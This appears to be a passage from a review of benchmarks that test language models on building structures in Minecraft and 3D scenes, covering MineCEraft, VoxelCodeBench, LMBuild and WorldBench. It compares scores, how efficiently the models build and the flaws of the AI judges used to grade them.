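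*MineAnyBuild* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 4,000 tasks, includes a separate creativity score. In the building tasks, models write out the blueprint and software constructs it, so the results don't depend on a controller. GPT-4.1 judged creativity, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the 13 models, with 3.24 out of 10. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, 41.02 out of 100, but more than a third of its points came from questions about spatial common sense, such as where a refrigerator belongs. These models are now old. The creativity score also has the same limitation as before, since it rates buildings one at a time.

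### Easier to satisfy, harder to do well

A vague instruction can be easier to satisfy than an exact one. In *VoxelCodeBench*, Zheng and Bordes (2026) had models write code that places small cubes in a 3D scene. People judged whether the shape was correct and rated its appearance from 0 to 10.

| Type of task | GPT-5: correct shape / appearance | Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct shape / appearance |
|---|---|---|
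| Placing things at exact positions | 87.5% / 6.8 | 90.3% / 6.8 |
| Constructing geometric shapes | 66.7% / 6.6 | 52.8% / 5.3 |
| Artistic scenes and objects | 97.5% / 4.9 | 89.5% / 4.2 |

Zheng and Bordes think the artistic tasks had high success rates because they are more open to interpretation, since any plausible cat satisfies "create a cat". But the artistic results also got the lowest ratings for appearance, so a high success rate on loose instructions may only mean that the standard for success is low.

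Another approach is to check the properties that every acceptable answer must have. In *MineCEraft*, Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) wrote 723 deliberately underspecified instructions, such as "Build a stone arch bridge", with no target structure. Programs check, among other things, whether the bridge's surfaces curve and whether every block connects to the ground. A failed check proves that something is wrong, but a bridge that passes every check could still be ugly.

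| Share of problems where the model succeeds | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right materials | 90.1% | 65.1% | 69.0% |
| Right shape | 37.8% | 31.6% | 20.4% |
| No floating blocks | 67.8% | 91.7% | 53.3% |
| All required checks | 39.6% | 38.3% | 26.6% |

Two people with graduate degrees in construction engineering solved about 90% of a 25-task sample. The models did not see what they had built, so vision might have helped them catch floating blocks.

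The habit of writing loops appears here too. To lay a 10 × 10 floor, a simple loop places every row in the same direction and goes back before starting the next, which takes 180 steps. Alternating direction with each row takes 99. Lee, Sidhu and colleagues score efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest possible path by the length of the actual one, so the simple loop scores 0.55. The three models in the table averaged between 0.56 and 0.60 across the benchmark.

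Models did better when a formula gave the answer. One task was to build the largest possible one-room cabin from 56 planks. Models often found the best solution, a hollow cube four blocks wide (4³ − 2³ = 56), but neither of the people did.

According to Princeton University's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, agents based on some of the strongest language models of March 2026 still struggled with hard, open-ended building tasks that required exploration and creativity.

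### What the newest models can build

*LMBuild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 objects outside Minecraft, such as a wheelchair. The user supplies only a label and a reference picture. The picture settles part of the design, but the agent still has to choose or make the parts and specify the joints and materials. The leading models nearly always produced sound structures that looked right, but they often left out functional parts or specified joints that didn't work.

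These objects have a similar fault to the solid houses, since a picture of the outside doesn't show how a thing works. When Liu and colleagues added a description of the required parts and functions to the prompt, the models included more of the right parts and the objects worked better. This supports the idea of working out the details before building, though here the details came from the benchmark rather than the agent's imagination.

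In *WorldBench*, Bakshi (2026) asked five models to write a program that displays a floating island made of blocks, with ten regions, moving water and changing seasons. The prompt is about 2,000 words long and far more specific than "a huge Minecraft volcano built of ice", but it leaves the layout and the design of each region largely to the model.

| Model | Score out of 280 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 210.8 |
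| GPT-6 Astra | 199.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 191.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 187.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 149.0 |

For most required items, half the points depend on finding the relevant code and half on seeing the item when the program runs. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's code included mist over the highlands, but no image showed any, so it received half the points for that item. Across the five worlds, 105 of the 365 required items Bakshi checked were in the code but not in the images. Some of these may have been present but out of view.

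The judge, which is made up of AI models, also makes mistakes. Bakshi removed five features from Claude Fable 5.1's island, and the judge still gave them 3.55 of their original 7.11 points. When it rescored the island, it also changed its verdict on 7 of 32 unchanged items. Small score differences between models therefore mean little.

The models did best on the open grassland, losing 11% of the available points on average, and worst on the jungle, where they lost 53%. Claude Fable 5.1 lost only 9% on its volcano. But Bakshi graded only one island from each model, so readers can't tell from the scores whether a second attempt would produce a different volcano.
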